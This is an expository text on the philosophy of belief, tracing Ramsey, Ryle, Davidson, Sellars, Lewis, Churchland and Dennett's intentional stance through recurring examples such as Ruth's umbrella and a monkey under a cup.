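The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey introduced the idea of using people's choices to separate their beliefs from their desires in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926. Betting was already an old way to measure confidence, but Ramsey saw that money is a poor unit. A second £10 may be worth less to someone than the first, and some people enjoy gambling while others hate it. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, calls Ramsey's difficulty the problem of the "simultaneous determination of belief and desire".

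Ramsey began with a proposition whose truth doesn't matter to the person in itself, which he called "ethically neutral". That a coin will land heads is usually a good example. Suppose that Ruth prefers cake to an apple, but doesn't mind which of these offers she gets:

- cake if the coin lands heads, an apple if it lands tails;
- an apple if the coin lands heads, cake if it lands tails.

If she thought heads more likely than tails, she would choose the offer that gives her cake for heads. She doesn't care which offer she gets, so she must believe in heads to degree ½. We therefore learn one of her degrees of belief before we know how much she likes cake.

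The coin can then measure her desires. If Ruth is indifferent between a book for certain and a toss of the coin for either a theatre ticket or a pencil, the book's value to her is halfway between the values of the other two. Repeating this with other prizes gives a scale on which, say, the pencil is worth 0 and the theatre ticket 10.

Now offer her the theatre ticket if it rains and the pencil if it doesn't, and look for a prize X that she would just as soon have for certain. Writing *v* for value,

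*v*(X) = *p* × *v*(ticket) + (1 − *p*) × *v*(pencil),

so

*p* = (*v*(X) − *v*(pencil)) / (*v*(ticket) − *v*(pencil)).

If X is worth 2, Ruth believes that it will rain to degree 0.2.

The method assumes that Ruth chooses whatever has the highest expected value for her and that her preferences are consistent. If she prefers cake to an apple and an apple to a pear, for example, she must prefer cake to a pear. There must be enough prizes to fill in the scale, and at least one neutral proposition that she believes to degree ½. Unless the description of each prize takes the weather into account, the prizes must be worth the same to her in rain and sunshine, which excludes sun hats. She must also understand the offers and trust whoever makes them, and the offers must not change her beliefs about the weather.

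Some of these assumptions are easier to do without than others. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* gives a theorem that doesn't need neutral propositions. Richard Jeffrey objected that Ramsey's offers can connect a prize to an event that the person knows could never bring it about. Bradley argues that Ramsey's method can be interpreted in a way that avoids this objection, and regards the method as in many respects still the best way to measure partial belief.

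Like the bets that Suppes cited, Ramsey's method takes some of the person's other attitudes for granted. But it answers the charge that any behaviour fits any belief. If Ruth prefers cake to an apple, an apple to a pear and a pear to cake, no combination of degrees of belief and fixed values will fit her choices. The method can't show that something inside her has the value 0.2, because someone whose choices all fit that number might have arrived at them in many different ways.

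### Ryle's brittle glass

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle thought that a belief could explain an act without being a hidden cause of it. He compared two ways of explaining why a glass broke. We can say that a stone hit it, which reports an event. Or we can say that the glass was brittle, which reports no event but describes how the glass would behave if anyone struck or twisted it sharply. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle argued that explanations by motives are of the second kind. To say that a man boasted from vanity is to say that he does whatever he thinks will win him admiration and envy, and that his boasting was an instance of this. It is not to report a twinge of vanity just before he spoke.

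Ryle put "believe" in roughly the same family as words for motives. A skater who believes that the ice is thin tells other people so, objects when they deny it, skates warily, shudders, and imagines what would happen if he fell in. When we explain his wariness by his belief, we place it in this pattern.

"The glass broke because it was brittle" is informative, though it may sound empty. We can infer from it that the blow need not have been unusually hard, and that another glass from the same set would probably break if a stone hit it. Similarly, "Ruth took the umbrella because she thinks it will rain" gives us reason to expect her to bring in the washing and to be surprised by a cloudless afternoon. Skinner's complaint that such explanations are empty applies only if the pattern of behavior they describe consists of nothing but the act they are meant to explain.

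Ryle also described how people settle such questions in practice. When a man gives up a well-paid post for a humble government job, we may wonder whether he did it out of patriotism or to escape military service. We can ask him, but he may not be frank, even with himself. So we look at what he says and does on other occasions to see whether he is timid and hates regimentation, or cares little about money and seems ready to sacrifice anything to help win the war. Nobody asks him which pangs he felt when he resigned. Ruth's washing is the same kind of evidence in the umbrella example, except that it comes with numbers.

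Ryle's argument against hidden causes is less convincing. He thought that if a motive were an inner feeling, nobody could ever check another person's motives, and guessing at them would be like "water-divining in places where well-sinking was forbidden". Even if a man reported an itch of vanity before he boasted, something else going on in him at the time might have caused the boast. This is a fair objection to treating motives as momentary feelings, but it has little force against a lasting state with many effects, since geneticists tested claims about genes long before they could observe them.

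Spelling out the pattern also raises a problem much like the one Chisholm found with "expects". Ryle's skater will skate warily only if he minds falling in, so a description of the pattern has to mention what he wants. Stich, in *The Theory-Theory*, concludes that behavioural definitions of mental terms are either false or circular.

The objection is decisive against replacing talk of belief with talk of movements. Ryle probably didn't want to do that, since he included thoughts and feelings in the pattern, as modern dispositionalists often do. He can accept that a description of what the skater would do has to mention beliefs and desires together, just as Ramsey's method has to measure them together.

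### Melden's driver

Other philosophers of the period went further and argued that a reason could not be a cause. Their best-known argument comes from A. I. Melden's *Free Action* (1961). Melden thought that reasons and acts are too closely connected for one to cause the other. This is almost the reverse of the objection about Ruth's umbrella, which was that the belief was too loosely connected with the act.

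*The Logical Connection Argument* (Cam, 1978) traces the reasoning to David Hume's principle that a cause and its effect are distinct, so we can conceive of either without the other. Melden's example is a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. Melden said that when we give the driver's motive, we describe more fully what he was doing, namely signalling. On this view there is one event with two descriptions, and an event can't cause itself. Melden also argued that we can't say what a desire is without mentioning what it is a desire to do. He called the connection between the two "a logical connection, not causal".

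Cam finds several different demands in Melden's book. One is that we must be able to describe a cause as something other than "the cause of E", where E is its effect. A stronger demand is that we must be able to describe the cause without mentioning E at all. A still stronger one is that we must be able to describe its intrinsic properties. A desire to raise one's arm seems to fail the second demand, but many beliefs easily meet it. We can describe Ruth's belief that it will rain without mentioning umbrellas, so the argument threatens desires and intentions more than it threatens beliefs.

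The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the standard reply in 1963. A causal relation holds between events, however we describe them. Suppose a spark from a frayed wire started a fire. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is then trivially true, but the spark and the fire are still two events, and the spark still started the fire. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, gives the example of a patient's pain, which we can describe as the pain the dentist's drilling caused. That description doesn't make the drilling and the pain the same event. Likewise, we may call the driver's movement "signalling" partly because of what caused it.

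If we describe a cause only by its effect, we do lose information. Reporting that the cause of the fire caused the fire doesn't explain the fire. So it is reasonable to demand another description of the spark before accepting it as an explanation, but not before accepting that it was a cause. Davidson thought that desires meet the demand for another description, because desires also show in people's feelings and other actions. He said "soluble" is less informative because it has a single test. Cam thinks Davidson didn't need to add this, because how we describe things doesn't affect what causes what.

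### The reason Ruth acted on

Davidson also gave his own argument that reasons are causes. He held that explaining an act by a reason involves attributing to the person a favourable attitude towards acts of some kind and a belief that this act is of that kind. But a person can have both and perform the act without doing it for that reason.

Suppose Ruth takes an umbrella. She thinks it will rain and wants to stay dry, but she also knows the umbrella belongs to her colleague and wants to return it. Both reasons make sense of the act, yet she may have taken it only because of the rain. So "because" must mean more here than that the reason makes sense of the act. Davidson's answer was that the reason she acted on is the one that caused her to act. Speaks points out that Davidson's main argument for this was that nobody had offered a real alternative.

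Ryle can offer one by asking what Ruth would have done if the forecast had been dry. If she would have left the umbrella at home, her taking it belongs to the pattern of someone who expects rain. Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, adds that we should describe the act more fully. In his example, Patrick walks to the fridge for a drink he believes is both filling and delicious. Curry says that walking there hungrily is a different act from walking there greedily, even if the two would look the same on film, and that if Patrick is hungry, only his belief that the drink is filling explains his hungry walk. This seems too quick, because "hungrily" is hard to understand here except as "because he was hungry", and that "because" was what needed explaining.

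Davidson's account is also incomplete. He later described a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He knows that loosening his grip would do this, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement, but he didn't let go intentionally, or for that reason. Davidson therefore needs to say that the reason must cause the act "in the right way", and Speaks asks whether this leaves his "because" as unexplained as his opponents'. Davidson had been careful to say only that causation was necessary for acting on a reason, not sufficient.

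His argument also shows less about inner states than people often suppose. Curry notes that Davidson agreed with Ryle that beliefs are dispositions. Strictly, on Davidson's view, the cause of an action is an event connected with the belief, such as the driver noticing his turn coming up. Davidson expected such events to have physical descriptions too, but he didn't think any precise law connected beliefs with actions. If he is right, something happened in Ruth that made her take the umbrella, but it doesn't follow that a neuroscientist could find a state in her that is her belief about the rain.

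His article nonetheless changed most philosophers' minds. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many of his contemporaries had been convinced that reasons could not cause anything, and people now often treat the opposite view as obvious.

### What people mean by "because"

Curry thinks philosophers and psychologists gave in too easily. He asks whether ordinary people who explain an act by a belief regard the belief as an inner cause of the act. This question is about what people mean, so even a clear answer would not settle what beliefs are.

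Curry relies on the philosopher Ned Hall's distinction between two kinds of causation. An effect *depends* on a cause if it would not have happened without it. A cause *produces* an effect if it brings it about through a process connecting the two. Dependence and production usually go together, but either can occur without the other. If Ann and Bill both throw stones at a window and Ann's gets there first, her stone produces the breakage, but the breakage doesn't depend on it, because Bill's stone would have broken the window a moment later. Conversely, if someone lifts a shutter and a stone then breaks the window behind it, the breakage depends on the lifting of the shutter, although the person who lifted it never touched the glass. Ryle could agree that acts depend on beliefs. Curry doubts that people think of beliefs as producing acts.

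Since the early 1980s, psychologists have studied how people attribute beliefs, often by testing whether a child understands that someone else has a false belief. Most children pass explicit versions of these tests at about age four. Those who pass also tend to be better at reasoning about what would have happened if things had been different. Curry points out that dependence requires just this kind of reasoning, so the correlation gives no special support to production.

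Research on how people explain behaviour gives him more evidence. Bertram Malle found that the more intentional people think an act is, the more likely they are to explain it by the agent's reasons, such as beliefs and desires. People also rate an act as more intentional after reading an explanation that gives a reason. Henry Wellman's laboratory found that about 70 per cent of young children's "why" questions ask for explanations of actions. Preschool children almost always gave physical explanations for movements with physical causes and psychological explanations for intended actions.

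These results show that, from an early age, people treat reasons differently from other explanations. Malle describes reasons as "causally generative", meaning that people see them as bringing about the decision to act, and the results don't show otherwise. Curry objects that Malle supports his description by citing Davidson rather than any experiment.

An experiment Tania Lombrozo published in 2010 comes closest to testing the distinction. She asked people to judge how far each of two agents had caused an outcome. The outcome depended on both agents, but a physical process connected only one of them to it. When the agents had acted intentionally, people gave the two very similar ratings. When people were thinking about accidents and mechanisms, the physical connection mattered as well. Curry takes this to show that people who explain things by purposes care about dependence, not production.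 But Lombrozo's participants were judging whether a *person* had caused an outcome, not whether a *belief* had caused a person to act. Someone could think that Ruth's belief produced her decision and still not care whether Ruth then pushed something or moved an obstacle out of its way.

Curry concedes that he hasn't shown Davidson's conclusion to be false. He claims that nobody has found evidence for it and that Ryle's view assumes less. Some philosophers still disagree with him about ordinary speakers. *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs* discusses Krzysztof Posłajko's book *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), which holds that ordinary speakers do regard beliefs as concrete inner causes. Curry notes that Posłajko doubts such beliefs are real. The article replies that people talk this way because they have to put a diffuse understanding of one another into separate sentences. The philosopher Annemarie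 Kalis argues that practices of attributing beliefs are too fluid and serve too many purposes for one account to cover them.

The best answer to Curry goes back to Ruth's two reasons. Suppose she would have taken the umbrella for her colleague even if the forecast had been dry, and for the rain even if the umbrella had been her own. Her act then depends on neither reason, just as the breakage depended on neither stone. Yet it seems sensible to ask which reason she acted on, and Ruth may be able to tell us. If ordinary people agree, they have something more than dependence in mind. A psychologist could test this by giving people such stories and asking why Ruth took the umbrella, but Curry cites no experiment that does so.

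Curry does leave room for a compromise. Ryle holds that a belief includes dispositions to have certain thoughts and feelings, and Curry accepts that such a thought or feeling may produce an act when it occurs. Ruth's belief that it will rain could then be a pattern in her life, while a passing thought about her suede shoes could have sent her back for the umbrella.

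## Beliefs as the posits of a theory, 1956–1972

### A genius among the neighbours

When Ruth goes back for the umbrella because of a passing thought about her suede shoes, nobody else sees or hears the thought. People learn to talk from one another, largely about things they can all see and hear, so it is puzzling how they came to talk about thoughts. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), answered with what he called "anthropological science fiction".

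He imagines ancestors who speak a "Rylean" language (named after Gilbert Ryle) that has no words for thoughts. They can describe public objects and say what would happen to them in various circumstances, so they can call a glass brittle. They can also say what someone's remark means and whether it is true, and they have begun to invent crude theories about unobserved causes.

Then a genius appears, also called Jones but not the man waiting for his aunt. He notices that his neighbours behave intelligently even when they are silent. A hungry woman may say "Here is an edible object" and eat it, but often she eats it without speaking. Jones proposes that something like speech goes on inside her in both cases and that, given her hunger, this inner speech is the true cause of her eating. When she does speak, her words are, in his theory, the last stage of the same process.

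Jones models these inner episodes, which he calls thoughts, on speech, and he explains where the likeness stops. Thoughts, like remarks, can be about things, but they involve no hidden tongue and make no sound. On Sellars's account, people understood what it was for a remark to mean something before they had any concept of a thought.

Jones teaches his neighbours the theory. At first Tom says "Dick is thinking that p" only on evidence from Dick's behaviour, and Dick has to use the same evidence about himself. Jones then trains Dick by applauding when he says "I am thinking that p" and the evidence strongly supports it, and frowning when it doesn't. Eventually Dick can report his thoughts fairly reliably without watching his own behaviour.

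Sellars did not mean this as history, and Tripodi's *Revisiting the Myth of Jones* restates it as a conditional claim that people with these resources would acquire the concept of a thought if they learned this theory and had this training. That would be enough to answer Ryle, who regarded talk of hidden inner episodes as a confusion. Sellars agrees that it would be confused to think of wood's inflammability as a hidden burning, but he sees no confusion in saying that still air contains molecules in constant motion. The thoughts Jones posits are in people as molecules are in the air. They can also be checked, because other people's behaviour was the evidence for them from the start and Dick's private reports came later.

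The story shows that Jones could have good reason to believe in thoughts, but not that he is right. He posits episodes of thought, but Ruth goes on expecting the 8.52 even while she is thinking about her crossword. His theory is about creatures that talk, so it does not cover Tinklepaugh's monkey. Jones also takes the meaning of speech for granted. Sellars says that "'Es regnet' means it is raining" implies something about the causes and effects of Germans saying "Es regnet", but is not shorthand for them. Explaining what makes a thought be about rain therefore still requires explaining what makes a remark be about rain.

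Sellars warned that it would be "most misleading" to call concepts of thinking theoretical, since we now use them to report as well as to explain, but many of his successors have described them that way.

### Three states defined at once

Jones explains his new terms by comparing thoughts with speech. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), the philosopher David Lewis showed how a theory could define its new terms without such a comparison.

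In his example, a detective tells a group of people that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the Ugandan gold fields, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and X met Z in the billiard room. The listeners have never heard of X, Y or Z, but by the end of the story they know what the names mean, because X is whoever did the things that X does in the story, and likewise for Y and Z. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard did all these things, in those roles, and no other three people did, then X is Plum. This follows from the detective's story and what the three did, so nobody needs to add it as a further hypothesis.

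Lewis proposed to treat the names of mental states in the same way. We collect the platitudes that everyone knows about how perceptions, beliefs, desires and other states affect one another and what people do. These are the detective's story, and the mental terms are its X, Y and Z. Lewis had described the general method two years earlier in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), and a theory of three sentences, about a monkey and a cup, is enough to show how it works:

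1. If banana goes under a cup in front of a monkey's open eyes, this puts her in a state of expectation, which makes her lift the cup.
2. If she is in a state of expectation and there is something else under the cup, this puts her in a state of surprise, which stops her hand.
3. Surprise puts her in a state of searching, which makes her turn the cup over and go behind the board until banana turns up.

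The first step is to join these into one long sentence, called T[expectation, surprise, searching]. The three words in brackets are the new terms, and we already understood all the others, including "banana" and "makes". Lewis didn't require the old words to describe only what people can observe.

Replacing the new terms with variables then gives T[x, y, z], which contains no mental terms. According to this formula, a banana going under the cup puts the monkey in x, x makes her lift the cup, x together with something else under the cup puts her in y, and so on.

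Next, say that something fits:

∃x ∃y ∃z T[x, y, z]

That is, there are three states related to one another and to cups and bananas in these ways. Philosophers call this the theory's Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey, who also found a way to measure belief. The sentence implies exactly what the original theory did about bananas, cups and hands.

Finally, define all three terms together:

(expectation, surprise, searching) = the one trio (x, y, z) such that T[x, y, z]

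Suppose physiologists later find that a certain state of the monkey's brain, N, is the x in the only trio that fits. Expectation is whatever occupies that role, and N occupies it, so expectation is N. Lewis expected that brain science would one day identify mental states in this way, and he allowed that different states might occupy the same role in different species.

Chisholm's definition of "expects" ended in a circle because each repair brought in another mental word. In Lewis's definition, expectation still depends on surprise and searching, but the right-hand side replaces those words with variables, y and z, and specifies each by what it does. To deal with the man who mistakes a stranger for his aunt, we lengthen the theory and add a variable w for taking someone to be her. His aunt's arrival usually puts him in w, a stranger in a similar hat occasionally does too, and w ends his search.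 His beliefs about which station he is in and his other desires need more variables and sentences, which make the definition longer but not circular.

The Ramsey sentence also gives a belief attribution content beyond the behaviour it explains, because it implies that a single state, x, is responsible for both the monkey's lifting the cup and her surprise at the lettuce. This would be false if, for example, she reaches for any cup that someone has just touched, and her hand stops because the fumbling behind the board has alarmed her. She might then do everything that Tinklepaugh saw without there being any such x. Lewis adds that an attribution implies general laws. "The monkey expects banana" is true only if some state occupies the role of expectation, and a state can occupy that role only if it is connected with behaviour by the right laws. If Lewis is right about what such statements mean,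 Skinner's complaint that "He is hungry" just repeats "He eats" fails.

Lewis did not believe that anybody had ever introduced mental terms as Jones did. He thought the story might still be a "good myth", meaning that the terms mean what they would have meant if it were true. As evidence, he noted that many philosophers had found behaviourism plausible. If platitudes about behaviour help to define mental terms, it is easy to see why someone might think they are the whole definition. He admitted that he had not tested the hypothesis.

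Three sentences are far too few for a real definition. Several states in the chain of events from the monkey's eyes to her hand might serve as x, such as a memory of the banana and a readiness to reach. In the 1970 article, Lewis held that if more than one set of things fits a theory, its new terms name nothing, because a role with two occupants has nothing that counts as *the* occupant. Adding sentences to the theory makes it less likely that several sets fit, but more likely that none does.

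### Propositions and kilograms

The toy theory covers only one content, that a banana is under a cup. But Ruth can expect the 8.52, or rain, or that her colleague will want the umbrella back. If each content needed its own variable and platitudes, nobody could finish writing down the theory.

Stich pressed this objection in *The Theory-Theory*, whose title is the philosopher Adam Morton's name for views like Lewis's. Someone who believes that Niger is west of Mali, and then learns that if it is, it has more than one million inhabitants, will typically conclude that it has more than one million inhabitants. The same goes for two million, three million and so on, so the belief has endlessly many typical effects. Most beliefs also have no typical cause that we could put into a platitude. One person decides that the economy is in bad shape when he sees the price of petrol, another when she opens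 a letter about her pay. Some beliefs, such as Stich's example that Buckingham Palace is full of pickles from floor to ceiling, have never had any causes or effects because nobody has held them.

He wrote that, as far as he knew, Lewis had not dealt with the problem, but Lewis had done so in a footnote to the 1972 article. Lewis wrote there that only one state of belief exists, that it relates people to propositions as temperature in centigrade relates objects to numbers, and that the platitudes about it begin "for any proposition".

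The philosopher Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, worked out the comparison, using mass as one of his examples. "Has a mass of n kilograms" becomes a description of something when we put a number in place of n. Physicists don't need a separate law for each number, because they can write:

For any x, f and m, if x has a mass of m and a net force of f acts on it, then x accelerates at f/m.

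A net force of 6 newtons makes a 2-kilogram trolley accelerate at 3 metres per second per second. The law applies just as well to a mass that nothing has ever had. Similarly, "believes that p" becomes a description of someone when we put a proposition in place of p, and one of Churchland's laws of folk psychology is:

Anyone who believes that p, and that if p then q, also believes that q, barring confusion, distraction and so on.

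This one sentence covers all Stich's conclusions about Niger. It even applies to the pickles, since anyone who believed that the palace was full of them, and that if so the royal family must have moved out, would conclude that the family had moved out. In the toy theory, the sentence about surprise becomes "if x expects that p and discovers that not p, x is surprised", which covers both the monkey's banana and Ruth's train.

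A law of this form also helps with the generality problem. The various signs of the 8.52's arrival have no sensory feature in common, but each makes Ruth believe that her train has arrived. This belief, together with her desire to be in Leeds, makes her pick up her bag. But the law doesn't specify which stimuli will produce this belief, since that depends on what else she believes.

The comparison with mass also removes a worry about causation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that propositions, if they are abstract objects, can't cause anything, so it may seem mysterious how a relation to one could get Ruth onto a platform. Numbers can't cause anything either. The trolley's mass holds it back, and we use the number 2 to say how much mass it has.

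Beliefs are less orderly than masses, though. A trolley with a mass of 4 kilograms has a mass of 2 + 2 kilograms whether or not anyone has done the sum, but people often fail to believe things that are logically equivalent to what they believe. Stich imagines Maggie, who believes that all Italians love pasta. If she learns that Sven is Italian, we expect her to conclude that Sven loves pasta. We don't expect this if she instead learns something that a clever logician would need a week to prove equivalent to "Sven is Italian". Many cases fall in between, and people disagree about which conclusions to expect. Churchland's "barring confusion, distraction and so on" doesn't settle them, because Maggie could miss such an equivalence without being confused or distracted.

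It is also much clearer how to assign numbers to masses than propositions to brain states. To find the trolley's mass, we can put it on a balance and see how many standard kilograms it takes to level the beam. Lewis's method suggests that, to find out whether a certain state of Ruth's brain goes with the proposition that the 8.52 will stop here, we should look for the assignment of propositions to her states that makes the platitudes true of her. This is sensible, but Lewis didn't write the platitudes out, and it is hard to be confident that only one assignment would fit.

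### Could the theory be false?

Lewis accepted that if beliefs are the posits of a theory, there may be no beliefs. He thought mental terms "stand or fall together", so if common-sense psychology fails, none of them names anything. A small mistake in the theory would not have this result. If the detective's only error is to say that Y went to the attic at 11.17 instead of 11.37, we still know who Y is. But phlogiston theory was wrong about nearly everything, so we say there was no phlogiston.

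Churchland agrees with Lewis that folk psychology is a theory, but thinks it is more like phlogiston theory than like the detective's story. He grants that it often lets us predict what people will do, but complains that it explains almost nothing about mental illness, sleep, creative imagination, differences in intelligence, or how anyone catches a ball on the run. He thinks it explains learning especially badly. In folk psychology, learning is acquiring and storing beliefs, but a child has to learn how to do that too, and babies and animals learn a great deal without any language. He doubts that we should model all thinking on sentences, since talking is a late and perhaps minor accomplishment of the brain.

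Churchland next objects to folk psychology's history. People once explained the wind by its anger and the moon by its jealousy, and have since had to give up such explanations for everything except people and the higher animals. Even there, Churchland says, we are hardly better at explaining behaviour than Sophocles was. He adds that physics, chemistry, evolutionary theory and neuroscience increasingly fit together, but that beliefs and desires don't fit with them. He compares folk psychology's position to that of alchemy as modern chemistry took shape. He concludes that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination, and he expects neuroscience to replace it eventually.

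The complaints vary in strength. Folk psychology's inability to explain sleep is a failing only if someone offers it as a complete theory of the mind. Otherwise it is no more a failing than genetics' inability to explain earthquakes. Churchland admits that a perfect theory wouldn't need to change, so his complaint about stagnation depends on the list of failures. The lack of fit with neuroscience is more worrying but not decisive, since Mendel's elements had no firm tie to chromosomes for about half a century. They did yield exact ratios in the meantime, though, and folk psychology has nothing so exact.

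Churchland also has to explain why a false theory works so well. In one of his imagined futures, neuroscientists describe the states of the brain as solid shapes in a space of four or five dimensions. A sentence that someone sincerely accepts is a one-dimensional projection of such a shape, rather like a shadow. It carries some information about the shape, enough for everyday prediction, but the laws of the brain are about the shapes, and no state in them matches what we call a belief. This is openly speculation. It does show that useful predictions don't guarantee that the things a theory posits exist. (Later eliminativists argued from actual neural networks.)

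Many people feel that this position refutes itself, since Churchland seems to believe that there are no beliefs. He compares them to a critic who argues that a man who denies the existence of vital spirit must be wrong, because without it he would be dead and his words would mean nothing. That argument assumes the theory in dispute. Churchland thinks that if meaningful speech seems to require beliefs, we may also need a new theory of meaning. He doesn't offer one, but the charge that his position refutes itself does seem to fail.

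### Jackson and Pettit on the Taj Mahal

According to *Presumptuous Naturalism*, Lewis's method became the basis of a programme known as the Canberra plan, which the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson did most to extend. Jackson and Philip Pettit (1990) use definition by role against Churchland in *In defence of folk psychology*. They agree that any theory can be radically mistaken, and say that folk psychology is in fact radically mistaken about the Taj Mahal, which has no beliefs or desires. But they argue that folk psychology is a purely functional theory, which defines its states by what they do and not by what they are made of, and that our evidence that we satisfy it is therefore "peculiarly strong".

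Someone who hears an electric kettle click off whenever the water boils can be almost certain that something in it responds to boiling and cuts the current. She may not know whether the mechanism is a metal strip or a chip, but she can't be wrong about that if she has made no claim about it. Folk psychology also leaves the mechanism unspecified. If it posits only that something in Ruth responds to weather forecasts and gets her to pick up umbrellas, it is hard to imagine a discovery in neuroscience that would refute it.

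Churchland had already argued that defences of this kind can protect any theory, however hopeless, by redescribing its posits as roles. He illustrated this with an invented defence of alchemy. Alchemists held that a spirit called mercury made metals shine and melt. As chemistry advanced, they could have said that "ensouled by mercury" just meant being disposed to reflect light, to liquefy when heated and to combine with certain other things, and so gone on claiming that alchemy was basically right.

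The parody works only because its alchemists have dropped most of their theory without saying so. They keep the claim that something in a metal makes it shine and melt, which is true. Chemistry refuted the rest, including the idea that a skilled alchemist could seed the spirits in baser matter and bring them to maturity. So whether Jackson and Pettit have answered Churchland depends on how much folk psychology includes.

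On a modest reading, the theory says very little, and Jackson and Pettit are almost certainly right. But people usually seem to mean something stronger, that the same belief gets Ruth to carry the umbrella, bring in the washing and answer "yes" when someone asks whether it will rain. Her behaviour is very good evidence that something in her causes each of these actions, but weaker evidence that a single state causes them all. If neuroscientists found that three unconnected mechanisms were responsible, the stronger theory would be false of Ruth, however well it had predicted her behaviour. The finding would not refute the modest theory, but by the standard Lewis set in 1970, there would be three candidates for her belief about the rain and no way to choose between them.

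## Dennett's intentional stance, 1971–1991

On Daniel Dennett's view, Ruth's belief about the rain belongs to a pattern in what she does and would do, and that pattern exists no matter how many mechanisms produce it. He would therefore not have to choose between three candidates for the belief. He came to this view partly by thinking about how to play chess against a computer.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

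In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move, which he calls stances.

From the *physical stance*, she finds out the exact state of the machine's parts and uses the laws of nature to trace what happens between her move and its reply. This would work in principle, but it would take far too long. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that an unplugged computer will do nothing.

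From the *design stance*, a chess player facing a computer ignores what the machine is made of and assumes that each part does its job. If she has the program, she can follow its instructions herself to work out the machine's reply to any move. We take the same stance when we expect a typewriter's bell to ring near the margin without knowing what makes it ring.

By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complicated for even their designers to predict from their design. A person playing against one can still use the *intentional stance*. She assumes that the program is good at pursuing its goals, such as winning pieces and giving checkmate, and asks what its best move would be, given the rules and its information. That information may include facts about her, such as that she can't see four moves ahead. If its best move is to take her rook, she predicts that it will do so.

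The design stance is riskier than the physical stance, and the intentional stance is riskier still. When someone plays chess against a computer, her design-stance prediction of its next move fails if a part breaks. Her intentional-stance prediction also fails if the program plays badly or if she is too weak a player to find the best move herself. She accepts the risk because she has no other practical way to predict the machine.

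Dennett called anything whose behaviour people can predict and explain in this way an intentional system. At first he didn't claim that such systems really have beliefs. He said we could call what the computer has "beliefs", "information" or "Intentional whatnots" and make the same predictions. Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) made a stronger claim. He wrote that if the intentional stance reliably predicts a great deal of what something does, then it is a believer in the fullest sense, and its beliefs are those attributed to it under the most predictive interpretation. He held that people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but that how well it works is an objective fact.

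### What Ruth ought to believe

*True Believers* also sets out the procedure. You decide to treat something as a rational agent and work out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Then you predict that it will do what best serves those desires if those beliefs are true.

Dennett's rule for beliefs is to attribute to an agent all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. For example, someone who has spent the morning in a room knows where the door is, but she probably doesn't know the ratio of people in spectacles to people in trousers, although she could easily have counted. His rule for desires is to attribute desires for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and for whatever the agent thinks is the best means to these.

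Ruth, for example, has a job in Leeds that starts at ten, and she passes the station timetable every day. She ought to believe that the 8.52 goes to Leeds and that a later train would make her late, and she ought to want to keep her job. So someone who had never seen her catch a train could predict that she should be on platform 2 at ten to nine on a working day.

A false belief needs a special explanation, which usually consists mostly of true beliefs. If the company withdrew the 8.52 last week and put the notice up at the other entrance, Ruth ought still to expect the 8.52, because the timetable she passes has always been right. So what someone "ought" to believe has to mean what is reasonable to believe on the evidence, even though such beliefs are sometimes false. Very specific desires can usually be attributed only to someone who can put them into words. Nobody could work out from a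 man's biological needs that he wants a two-egg mushroom omelette with a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy, but he can say so when he orders.

The procedure doesn't always pick out one action, but it can still narrow the possibilities considerably. Dennett points out that in a typical chess position the rules allow a great many moves, but perhaps only half a dozen have any merit.

### Centres of gravity and lost socks

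Dennett thinks that beliefs are abstract objects, roughly like centres of gravity. Nobody expects to find a wardrobe's centre of gravity by sawing the wardrobe open, and it may well be in the empty space between two shelves. Yet it has a definite location. Putting heavy books on the top shelf raises it, and the wardrobe falls over when it is no longer above the base.

Stich (2011) says in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay first published in the early 1980s, that Dennett took the terms *illata* and *abstracta* from Hans Reichenbach. Illata are things that a theory posits, such as electrons, and abstracta are things that we define for the purposes of calculation. The distinction is close to MacCorquodale and Meehl's between hypothetical constructs and intervening variables. Lewis's definition makes an expectation one of the illata, because it defines the expectation as whatever state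 occupies a certain role. Dennett put the beliefs of folk psychology among the abstracta, although he also said that the ordinary notion lies somewhere between the two.

Abstract objects are easy to define, however, and some are useless. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gives the example of his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that contains all the socks he has ever lost. It has as precise a position as any centre of gravity, but nobody can predict anything with it. He also reports that critics disagreed about his comparison of beliefs to centres of gravity. Peter Smith objected that centres of gravity are only useful fictions, and Fred Dretske objected that they are perfectly real. Dennett needed a test to explain why beliefs are more like centres of gravity than like the lost sock center.

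### When a pattern is real

Dennett's test for whether a pattern is real uses the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness. A series is random if no exact description of it is shorter than a list of its members. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than the list.

Dennett illustrates this with six pictures, each made of 900 black and white dots. The same program produced all of them by printing five black bars on a white background and changing some of the dots at random. The bars are obvious with 1 per cent of the dots wrong and still visible with 25 per cent wrong, but at 50 per cent only speckle remains.

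We can do the arithmetic on a single row of 64 dots. Suppose that the row consists of blocks of eight, alternately black and white, and that the printer has got two dots wrong. Listing the colours takes 64 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Alternatively, we could send:

- the length of the blocks, from 1 to 64 (6 bits);
- the colour of the first block (1 bit);
- the number of wrong dots, from 0 to 63 (6 bits);
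- the position of each wrong dot (6 bits each).

With two wrong dots, this comes to 13 + 2 × 6 = 25 bits, far fewer than 64. With eight it comes to 61, which saves only 3 bits, and with nine it comes to 67, which is more than 64.

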